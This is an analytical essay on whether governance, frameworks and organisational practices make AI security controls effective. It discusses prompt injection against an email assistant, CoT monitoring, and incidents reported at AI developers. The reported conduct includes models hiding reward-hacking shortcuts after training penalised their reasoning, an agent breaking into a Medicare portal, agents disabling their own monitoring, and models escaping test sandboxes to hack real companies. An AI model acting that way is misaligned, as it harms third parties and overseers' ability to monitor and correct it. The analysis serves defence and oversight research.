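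The 56% does not show that most organisations would be slow, because many respondents work in audit or privacy and would not shut a system down themselves. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026) reports that 39% did not even know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process. The confident answers are more worrying. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour, but ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% had a documented and regularly tested process. At least five in eight of the confident respondents therefore had no such process. A rehearsal would take a few people an afternoon, so the problem is more a lack of attention than a lack of money.

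### Do well-resourced organisations differ in other ways?

Larger and academic institutions had far higher breach rates in Kwon and Johnson's data, and they probably also had bigger security budgets than small clinics. A simple comparison could therefore make bigger budgets look harmful, just as one made security tools look harmful in Angst and colleagues' hospital study.

The bias can also make resources look more effective than they are. A company that can afford a full security team can usually afford new computers and good managers too, and any of these might explain its low losses. They might also explain why optimistic CISOs in the IANS survey more often had fully staffed teams.

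Comparing a company with itself on different days would avoid most of these difficulties, because the number of alerts varies while the detector, the managers and the staff mostly stay the same. Researchers could plant harmless test attacks on randomly chosen days and check whether staff miss more of them when there are 800 alerts than when there are 400. If they do, having less time for each alert makes the detector less effective. Thurner and colleagues suggest a similar experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without help from a language model.

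A shortage of reviewers must limit a detector that relies on them, because nobody can act on an alert that nobody reads. The alert calculation doesn't depend on comparing rich companies with poor ones, but its figures are invented, so we can't use it to estimate how large that limit is in real companies.

### What small organisations gain from managed services

A small company may need an analyst available around the clock even if it has too few alerts to keep one busy. Covering all 168 hours of a week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. A managed security provider can share those people among many customers.

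The gain could be large even if the provider is mediocre. Suppose a small company has a detector that flags 95% of attacks and produces 60 alerts a day, but the company's only IT employee has time to review six. That employee will catch 9.5% of attacks. A provider that reviews every alert but recognises only 70% of the flagged attacks, because it doesn't know the company well, will catch 66.5%.

Some evidence suggests that outsourcing helps in practice, since Liu and colleagues found fewer breaches at universities that outsourced their security. But Li and colleagues found that security tools did less to prevent external breaches at hospitals closely tied to outsourced IT networks. Neither study concerned AI systems.

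Companies may also buy managed services too late or buy less than they need. In an older survey described by Becker's Spine Review, two-thirds of businesses hired a security vendor or managed provider only after an attack, and 84% said their provider did not actively search for hidden intruders. The security company that commissioned the survey stood to benefit from that finding.

With AI, it is often unclear what the provider is supposed to do. SC Media's *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses* (2026) reports that responsibility for AI risks is increasingly falling on managed service providers, often without clear frameworks, and that small and medium-sized businesses struggle most with governance. If a provider sees at three in the morning that an attacker has taken over a customer's email assistant, and the contract doesn't let the provider switch the assistant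 off, it has to find someone at the company who is awake and has the authority to do so.

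## Does the quality of a security framework matter?

A good security framework would prompt a company to settle in its contract whether its provider may switch off a hijacked assistant, so that a provider who discovers the hijacking at night already knows. Frameworks could help companies close many similar gaps, but those for AI are new, some of the most relevant are unfinished, and researchers have hardly begun to measure their effects.

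### How a framework could change a control's effect

A framework affects security only through what people do after reading it. A good framework could have helped the invented company, whose filter missed the email assistant, in five ways:

1. It names the threat. The security team learns that attackers hide instructions in emails, and looks for applications that read them.
2. It selects a control, so the team does not have to compare every product on the market.
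3. It assigns an owner, who has to answer for the filter on each application.
4. It demands evidence, such as the result of a test attack on each application.
5. It sets a date for review, by which time the company may have an eleventh application.

In the chain model, selecting a better control raises efficacy. The other four steps mostly raise coverage and configuration, or stop them from slipping.

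Only part of a security framework's effect is moderation. The framework moderates a filter's effect if the same filter stops more attacks in a company that follows the framework than in one that doesn't. If the framework leads a company to buy a filter it would otherwise have gone without, the filter mediates the framework's effect. A study that compares incidents with and without a framework, but doesn't record which controls each company runs, can't separate moderation from mediation.

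### From a sentence about permissions to a test that can fail

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a draft from NIST, advise companies to give AI agents "only the permissions necessary to carry out their role". No company could fail a test of that sentence alone, because a manager can call any permission necessary. The invented company would have to turn it into something more definite:

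1. *Role.* The email assistant's owner writes down its job, which is to read suppliers' emails and answer colleagues' questions about invoices.
2. *Permissions.* The owner lists what the job requires: reading one mailbox, looking up invoices and sending messages to colleagues. The company forbids everything else.
3. *Identity.* The security team gives the assistant its own account, as the draft also recommends. With an employee's account, the assistant would have all of that employee's access, and the logs would not show which of them had acted.
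4. *Test.* A tester uses the assistant's account to look up an invoice, open the payroll file, change a supplier's bank details and email an outside address. The first attempt should succeed and the other three should fail.
5. *Review.* The tester repeats the test every quarter and whenever somebody connects a new tool.

If the payroll file opens, the company has failed, however good its written policy is.

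A pass shows that the company enforces its list, but the list may allow too much. An owner who wants to avoid complaints could add payroll to it. The security team can check for this by comparing the list with the logs and questioning any permission the assistant has not used for three months. A pass also doesn't show that the assistant resists injected instructions. Enforcing the list limits what an attacker can do with a hijacked assistant, so in Choi's model it would reduce the damage from a breach but not its probability.

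A framework can't specify the first two steps, because they depend on what the assistant is for. It could state the last two in a general form, for example by requiring companies to test forbidden actions from the agent's own account whenever its tools change. That requirement would leave a careless company much less leeway than the advice to grant only necessary permissions.

### Five criteria

Three criteria matter besides *testability* and *threat coverage* (how many of the relevant attacks a framework addresses). A framework has *precision* if two competent readers would do roughly the same thing when following it. It has *priorities* if it sets out what a company should do first, and *upkeep* if its publisher revises it as attacks change.

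Priorities matter most to companies with few staff. NIST's draft profile covers 106 outcomes, so a company that dealt with one a week would need about two years to finish. Depending on the order in which it dealt with them, the company's email assistant might keep its access to payroll for three weeks or for most of the two years.

The criteria can conflict. Wider threat coverage makes a framework longer, and a precise rule about today's agents will go out of date sooner than a general one. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. If security needs continuous updating, so do precise frameworks, and a publisher that takes three years to produce each edition may do better to write general rules.

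### How the main documents compare

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide to all the risks of AI, from unfair decisions to attacks. The draft Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt the agency's catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI system. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls for individual AI deployments, while its *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) describes a model for whole security programmes.

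| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Help with limiting an agent's permissions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Published in 2023, under revision | A general process for managing risk |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft from December 2025 | A short rule with high priority |
| Control overlays | Outline for predictive AI only | None yet, as the overlays for agents are still proposals |
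| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published, with certification available | A management process that could include such a rule |
| AI Controls Matrix | Published, with a questionnaire for AI providers | A catalogue to choose controls from |
| AI Security Maturity Model | Published in May 2026 | Objectives for agents' identities and access, with evidence to check |

NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework to suit any use of AI, so it is imprecise and weak on particular threats. Most of the CISOs in the IANS survey said their organisations aligned with it, but an organisation could align with it without restricting any agents. The current revision may not help. The White House has told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but those cuts would not make the security guidance more precise. A planned supplement for critical infrastructure looks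 more promising because NIST intends it to point operators towards specific practices.

The Cyber AI Profile is better on priorities. For securing AI systems, it gives top priority to only two of its six outcomes on identity and access: separate identities for AI systems and limited permissions. A security team with little time could start with those two. But Megas and colleagues admit that setting priorities is "a subjective exercise", and one of their choices looks doubtful. For incidents involving AI, they recommend plans for restoring earlier versions of the model and possibly of its training data, which is what the invented company needed after an attacker changed its fraud labels. They put these plans in the last of three priority groups, although they add that this group still matters.

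Many entries in the profile consist mainly of the sentence "Standard cybersecurity practices apply", which is useful mainly to companies that already know those practices. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026 but does not seem to have done so by early December.

The control overlays should be more precise, because NIST intends them to guide implementation. It has proposed five, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems, but has so far released only the outline for predictive AI, so companies don't yet have a detailed NIST rule on agents' permissions. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

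ISO/IEC 42001 covers areas such as leadership, staff competence and the life cycle of AI systems. An auditor who certifies a company against it has examined how the company manages AI, so the certificate is evidence of governance maturity. It doesn't show, for example, that the company's email assistant is unable to open the payroll file.

The Cloud Security Alliance's maturity model is the most testable. It has twelve categories and five levels. Each category has one to three objectives at every level above the first, making between 48 and 144 in total. A companion document lists the evidence assessors should examine for each objective, such as logs and configurations. The Alliance recommends reassessment about once a year and advises most organisations not to aim for the top level, because the extra protection is often not worth the cost.

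Its levels are still a poor measure for research. Experts chose the objectives to distinguish one level from the next, and nobody has shown that companies at higher levels have fewer incidents. A company may replace an objective with its own equivalent, so two companies at level 3 may have done different things. The association also suggests starting with a 30-minute self-assessment, which may reflect a company's confidence as much as its security. Technical controls count towards the levels too, so the levels do not measure governance alone.

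### Cisco's comparison

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) rates five sets of guidance on seven dimensions, including supply chains, multi-agent systems, and attacks that use images or sound. The five are Cisco's own framework; ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the research organisation MITRE; NIST's taxonomy of attacks; the top-ten lists of risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit; and guidelines from AI developers.

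| Guidance | Full coverage | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| OWASP's lists | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| AI developers' guidelines | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Cisco's framework | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Cisco's perfect score is unsurprising, since its researchers chose dimensions that closely follow the principles behind their framework. One dimension, "unified integration", nearly describes the framework itself. Another, content safety, concerns harmful text and images more than security. Without those two dimensions, the other four frameworks have three "none" ratings instead of eight. ATLAS receives one for multi-agent systems, and ATLAS and OWASP each receive one for attacks through images or sound. Those three ratings are the most useful part of the comparison for a company choosing a framework, if it uses multi-agent systems or systems that accept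 images or sound.

The ratings also look inconsistent. Chang and colleagues rate NIST's taxonomy as partial on AI security and OWASP's lists as full, although they praise NIST's technical depth and criticise OWASP for stopping at ten risks. They rate OWASP as partial on multi-agent systems, although one of its two lists is entirely about agents. The comparison is also a year old. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft update of its taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agents. The draft is open for comment until 18 December, so NIST's rating on multi-agent systems may soon be out of date.

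Threat coverage is only one of the five criteria, and Cisco's framework is much weaker on some of the others. It lists 40 attack techniques and 112 variants, which is a good basis for planning tests, but a catalogue matching controls to those techniques is still a future goal. A company using the framework today would learn that agents can misuse their tools, but would need another document to choose controls to prevent this.

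### A maturity score that rises by construction

*Governing Bring Your Own AI*, the September 2026 maturity model for AI tools that employees bring to work, has a similar gap between coverage and protection. It rates a company from 1 to 5 using this formula:

score = 1 + 4 × (0.4R + 0.3C + 0.3T)

T is the share of seven families of technical controls (such as software that blocks confidential data from leaving) that the company has running. C is how much of the existing frameworks the company can enforce on employees' personal accounts. R is the reduction in risk. The score rises from 1.3 at the lowest level of maturity to 4.3 at the highest.

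T has to rise, because the model defines each level by the controls it adds. C has to rise as well, because the model calculates it from T:

C = 1 − 0.77 × (1 − 0.9T)

R depends on mitigation weights that the researchers took from published work or assumed. To see how little the score depends on real protection, suppose that none of the controls reduces risk at all, so that R is always zero:

| Level | Control families running | Score if the controls do nothing |
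|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 7 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1 of 7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3 of 7 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 6 of 7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 7 of 7 | 3.3 |

Two thirds of the rise remains, so a company could climb from level 1 to level 5, more than double its score and be no safer. The researchers changed several of the model's parameters and the score always rose, but they acknowledge that the model's structure guarantees this. They describe the model as directional, not empirical, and leave validation to future work.

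The model does highlight a real weakness in the older frameworks, which were written for AI systems that a company owns. A rule about access permissions is hard to enforce on an employee's personal chatbot account. The model assumes that a framework keeps only a quarter of its coverage in that case. That fraction is a guess, but some loss of coverage is plausible.

In one of the incidents the researchers describe, an employee of a community bank used a personal account and device in 2026 to give customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. Blocking sites on the bank's own network does little to stop someone using a personal device elsewhere, so the tighter access was probably the more useful change.

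The researchers propose a laboratory test that would use a simulated document store and scripted employees to measure how much data escapes under different sets of controls. The test would replace the assumed value of R with a measured one, but it would not show whether real employees behave like the scripts.

### Certification and insurance claims in the UK

The best-known evidence that a framework reduces harm comes from general cybersecurity. The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations of any size that have a set of basic technical controls, such as firewalls and prompt security updates. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a 2024 speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said the government could now "prove" that the scheme works, because certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than "those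 without it".

A 92% reduction means uncertified organisations were 12.5 times as likely to claim as certified ones. This is more than twice the largest ratio Marsh McLennan found for any single control, which is reason to look closely at who was in each group. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency behind the scheme, says the figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification.

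Organisations choose whether to seek certification, and careful ones are probably more likely to do so. Certified organisations could therefore make fewer claims even if certification has no effect. Suppose that 1% of careful organisations and 15% of careless ones make a claim each year, whether or not they are certified. If every certified organisation is careful but only a fifth of the others are, the claim rate will be 1% for certified organisations and 12.2% for the rest, which makes the certified rate 92% lower.

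That example assumes a very large difference between careful and careless organisations. If only 5% of the careless ones made claims, selection alone would produce a 76% reduction, and certification would have to cut claims by a further two thirds to reach the reported 92%. Cyber Essentials therefore probably does some good, but the 92% figure overstates its effect by an unknown amount.

The free insurance may also distort the figure. An organisation that receives a policy automatically may forget about it and not claim after an attack. If the uncertified organisations chose to buy their insurance, they would be more likely to remember it, and they might have bought it because they expected trouble. Either effect would widen the gap in claims even if both groups were equally secure.

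The UK government also commissioned an independent evaluation, which was more thorough but relied heavily on what organisations reported. The evaluators surveyed 606 current and former users of the scheme, interviewed 33 of them and ran a separate comparison survey. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) reports that 80% of those surveyed agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack. This is the opinion of people who had mostly chosen to pay for certification. The evaluation's figure of 80% fewer insurance claims comes from the NCSC's 2023 annual review.

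The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasts the government's praise for the scheme with record numbers of cyberattacks in Britain. The attacks are weak evidence against certification. Only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations (0.6%) held a certificate in early 2024, so the national total would have been almost the same even if none of them had been attacked. The low uptake does show that a voluntary framework can achieve little when few organisations use it.

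Even a perfect comparison of claims would not show that the framework makes controls work better. Certified organisations have both the certificate and the controls, so the controls alone may explain why they make fewer claims. Researchers would need to compare them with organisations that have the same controls but no certificate.

A better study could use suppliers whose customers suddenly require certification, because those suppliers would not have chosen it themselves. Researchers could compare the change in their number of incidents with the change at similar suppliers whose customers did not require it. Clark said that organisations that require certification from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers, but such organisations probably also vet their suppliers more carefully in other ways.

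No study seems to have linked any AI security framework to fewer incidents, so AI lacks even a flawed figure like the 92%. The lack of studies is not yet evidence that such frameworks fail, because the Cloud Security Alliance's model is only seven months old and NIST's rules for agents are still drafts or proposals.

### Checklists and judgement

A checklist can draw attention away from a danger that a specialist has already noticed. Suppose the invented company's security specialist has ten days before an audit and knows that the email assistant can open the payroll file. The auditor will ask for an AI policy, training records and a register of approved tools. The specialist will probably spend the ten days on those, and the company will pass the audit by symbolic adoption, with the payroll file still exposed.

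A shared checklist also gives everyone who uses it the same blind spots. If 1,000 companies protect themselves only against the attacks in one published framework, anyone who finds a new attack can use it against all of them.

Defenders of checklists usually reply that most organisations have no specialist whose judgement a checklist could displace. The owner of a small firm can't be expected to work out which permissions an AI agent should have, but can follow an instruction to remove its access to payroll. The UK evaluation concluded that Cyber Essentials protects organisations of all sizes, including larger ones that already use other standards. Flexible AI frameworks may be less helpful to small firms than checklists. The Cloud Security Alliance calls its model "a set of guidelines, not a mandate" and leaves each organisation to choose its own targets, which is sensible for a bank with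 a security department but difficult for a firm without one.

The conflict is smaller when the checklist is good. If the audit had tested the assistant's permissions, the specialist would have spent the ten days on the right problem. A framework could therefore require a short list of tests and let companies with specialists choose how to pass them. One company might restrict the assistant's account, while another might install CaMeL or keep payroll on a separate network. Any of these would pass if a tester with control of the assistant couldn't open the file.

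## Do the same factors matter inside companies that build the strongest models?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ large numbers of machine learning and security specialists and could afford any of the controls described so far. If their controls still fail for organisational reasons, money and expertise are not enough. Their recent incidents also involve AI systems themselves, which most breach studies do not cover. However, most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies. They describe what went wrong more fully than how their staff let it happen, so the organisational explanations below are mostly inferences.

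### A penalty on the wrong text

Advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor that text because a model that is about to cheat often writes that it will. This control works only if developers don't penalise the reasoning during training, because a model penalised for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google made this mistake. It had meant to penalise shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

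| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the terms used | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement while shortcuts were probably becoming more common. If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46.

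The penalty probably caused the change, because the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often in a comparable run where its reasoning was hidden from the grader, the program that scores its work. But this was one small run, and it did not contribute to any production model.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally let graders see models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened in about 8% of the training episodes of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier Anthropic models, and the company had already found a separate, much smaller error in one of them. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found the mistake in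 the training of several models the company had already released. OpenAI found no clear harm to its ability to monitor those models.

Checking changes before they take effect (change control) could have caught some of these errors. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the grader receives. The table gives the chance that such a sample would include at least one faulty example.

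| Share of training episodes affected | Chance of including one |
|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's larger error) | 99.98% |
| 1.5% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% |
| 0.01% (just above Anthropic's smaller error) | 1% |

Someone checking examples by hand also has to know that the grader should not see the reasoning. For the rarest error, they would have to read about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing it, so an automatic test makes more sense. Software can change the reasoning, leave the rest of the episode unchanged, and check whether the score changes. Such a test would probably have caught Google's mistake too, but only if Google had required it for small experimental runs as well as production models.

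Redwood Research estimates that noticing Anthropic's larger error should have taken a few person-hours, and building a fairly reliable check a couple of person-weeks. Anthropic clearly had enough staff for that. Redwood Research speculates that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them. It adds that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on the models' reasoning at the time, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority.

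The explanation may instead be technical. Three companies with different managers made the same kind of mistake, which suggests that it is easy to make with current training software. If the software withheld the reasoning from graders by default, nobody would have to remember to check.

Even perfect checks on the grader might not keep a model's reasoning honest. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* points out that training a model on its final answers can also change how it reasons, and that a new model trained on an older model's outputs can inherit unreliable reasoning from it. Redwood Research thinks either effect could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's small amount of accidental grading.

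### Twenty-nine days before an email

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent ran instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account. It read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

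Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how long the news took to arrive:

| Period in 2026 (Australian dates) | Days | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI had documented it but had not told the agency |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The news made its way to the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials |

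OpenAI's 29-day delay is the clearest organisational failure in any of these cases, because no technical obstacle prevented the company from sending a warning. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI waited because it wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It eventually wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day. They opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived.

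Faster escalation could not have prevented the breach, but it would have given others less time to use the same flaw. The agency's security team confirmed the flaw five days after the email. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had responded as quickly, the team would have confirmed it around 17 August instead of 15 September.

The breach itself has a more technical explanation. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and could reach the internet, and the portal had a serious flaw. Proper isolation would have stopped the agent regardless of how OpenAI handled its emails. People who put technical design first can therefore cite the breach in support of their view, while the delay supports the joint view.

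The 54-day delay is harder to explain. OpenAI found the breach when it reviewed billions of past runs after a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evidence had presumably been in its records since June, but apparently nobody had looked for it. OpenAI may not have assigned anyone to look, or it may have had no software that could search so many runs as they happened. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

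In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models' access to agencies' systems and for its own response. It named four affected agencies and set up a local taskforce, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*. Its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman (2026) in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. A useful test of those measures would be to plant a fake incident in the training records and time how long the warning takes to reach the right person at the affected organisation.

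### Three break-ins that Google did not disclose

In May 2026 Google's Gemini model guessed passwords and got into the websites of three real companies during a test of its hacking ability. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes this to a mistake Google's testing partner made when setting up the test. Isolation was the control that failed, and the organisational factor was that Google relied on its partner to configure it.

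The contractor, Irregular, was also involved in similar incidents with models from Meta and OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Part of the common cause may therefore lie with one small supplier, so these incidents should not be counted as independent evidence of weak governance at three AI developers.

The damage also depended on how the model behaved once isolation had failed. Google says Gemini thought the websites were part of the test and stopped each time. Anthropic describes a worse case, in which Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic attributes its incidents partly to models misreading evidence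 in this way and partly to their recklessness in pursuing a task.

This suggests a technical protection against organisational mistakes. A model that reliably checks whether its target is real would do less harm when a contractor sets up a test wrongly. The two cases don't show how much less, because the models had different tasks.

Google did not disclose the break-ins until the Wall Street Journal approached it, because it did not regard them as "misalignment", meaning a model that pursues the wrong goals. A company's definition of a reportable incident can therefore determine whether outsiders hear of one. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had been one of the only AI developers without a disclosed security lapse. A researcher who compared the companies' public records in August would have rated Google too highly, just as breach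 records can make hospitals with poor detection look more secure than they are.

The few disclosed cases show that wealth and expertise do not guarantee that a company will notice a faulty training run or promptly warn the victim of a breach. They can't show how often such failures happen, or whether stronger governance would make a particular control work better. Answering those questions would require information about cases that never became public, including faulty runs that a reviewer stopped in time. A company that caught 99 such mistakes and missed one would have the same public record as a company that made only one mistake and missed it.

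### Evaluators inside the companies

One response is to let outsiders see more. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

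OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The companies' limits are understandable, since an evaluator with staff access will see trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses. But the confidential facts may be the ones readers need. When Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's account of the accidental grading, the most important missing fact was how much training OpenAI had done, which the company treats as commercially sensitive. Without it, Redwood Research could not work out whether a weak influence on the grader, repeated over an enormous number of episodes, might have taught the model to hide something.

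After Redwood Research criticised a draft that OpenAI had shared, OpenAI added answers to most of the important questions. Redwood Research largely agreed with the conclusions, but warned that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI was reporting selectively. An embedded evaluator could check the secret figure and publish a judgement. Readers would then have to trust the evaluator, which is easier than trusting the company but not as good as seeing the evidence.

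The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while METR depends on Anthropic's continued agreement. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also become reluctant to embarrass them. In the research on internal auditors, good relationships were associated with more reported weaknesses, not fewer, but those auditors did not have to negotiate access with the people they inspected.

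Because METR is present at both companies, its staff could ask them the same questions, such as how many training runs go through a test of the grader's inputs, and compare the answers without relying on either company's own definitions. But both companies would share any blind spots that METR has.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Another response is to give the people who run the controls more time. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues.

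The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is a serious criticism if the delay is meant to slow AI down, but it matters less if the aim is to repair controls before training starts, because security staff still get the full six weeks.

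How far Anthropic's security team can reduce its backlog during the delay depends on how many new weaknesses it learns of. Suppose, with invented figures, that the team has 120 known weaknesses to fix, fixes 15 a week and normally learns of 10 new ones a week. After six weeks it would have 90 left. If the delay also stopped new weaknesses from appearing, it would have 30 left. Smaller research projects are continuing, so the actual benefit is probably between these two cases. Outsiders can't check this unless Anthropic publishes what it repaired.

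Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that organised a public statement against the company in November, criticises its decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. A voluntary delay is better evidence of substantive adoption than a written policy, because it shows that managers were willing to give something up for security on one occasion, but they may not do so again when a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

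Any later improvement might have a technical explanation instead. If Anthropic had fewer incidents in 2027, the reason might be better software that its engineers would have finished in January anyway.

### People in RAND's security levels

An attacker who stole a model's weights could run the model without any of its developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the attackers that a company can probably stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, level 2 covers professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 covers criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 covers the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 covers their highest-priority operations.

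These levels include organisational measures because encryption and firewalls do not stop an employee who has permission to use the weights. The RAND report recommends keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access and running a programme to detect insider threats. A company that installs all the technical controls but gives too many people access will not reach the higher levels.

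The risk of theft rises with the number of people who have access to the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing the weights or being tricked or forced into handing them over. If 1,000 people have access and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 63%, compared with 5% if only 50 people have access.

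Technology can reduce this dependence on staff. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold Anthropic's model weights. If the weights took up a terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, which gives monitoring staff time to notice. The limit also protects against employees, as long as no single employee can raise it. However, the security standard Anthropic adopted with these measures did not cover sophisticated insiders.

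RAND assumed the joint view when it set its levels and did not test it. Experts judged which measures each level needs. Nobody has published a count of attempted thefts by level, and one would be hard to collect because the attacks that matter most at levels 4 and 5 are rare and the attackers try to leave no trace.

### What three state laws will record

Three American states have passed laws requiring large developers of advanced AI to disclose more about their safety practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers will have to publish frameworks and report critical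 incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Incident reports under these laws may reveal little about the kinds of failure described here. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under that definition, OpenAI probably did not have to report the Medicare breach, and Google probably did not have to report its training mistake or Gemini's break-ins.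 The reporting deadlines would not have helped the Australian agency much either, because the reports go to the state, not the victim.

From 2027, California will publish an anonymous, aggregated summary of the incident reports each year. Researchers could use it to track the number of serious incidents over time, but not to link an incident to the company's governance. The published frameworks do identify each company, but they record what it promises to do, so on their own they have the weakness that sceptics see in AI policies generally.

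The Illinois audits could produce the most useful data, because auditors will visit every large developer each year, including those that have reported no incidents. But if auditors only compare each company with its own framework, a company with modest promises could get a better result than one with ambitious promises and stronger security. There will also be too few companies for a statistical test to separate the effect of governance from their other differences. Repeated audits would be more informative about changes within a company, such as whether it caught more faulty training runs after appointing someone to check them.

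Auditors could make the results comparable by asking every company for the same few records. These might include the share of training runs in which somebody tested what the grader could see, and the number of days between discovering an incident and telling those affected. In the Medicare portal incident, OpenAI took 29 days to tell those affected after discovering it.
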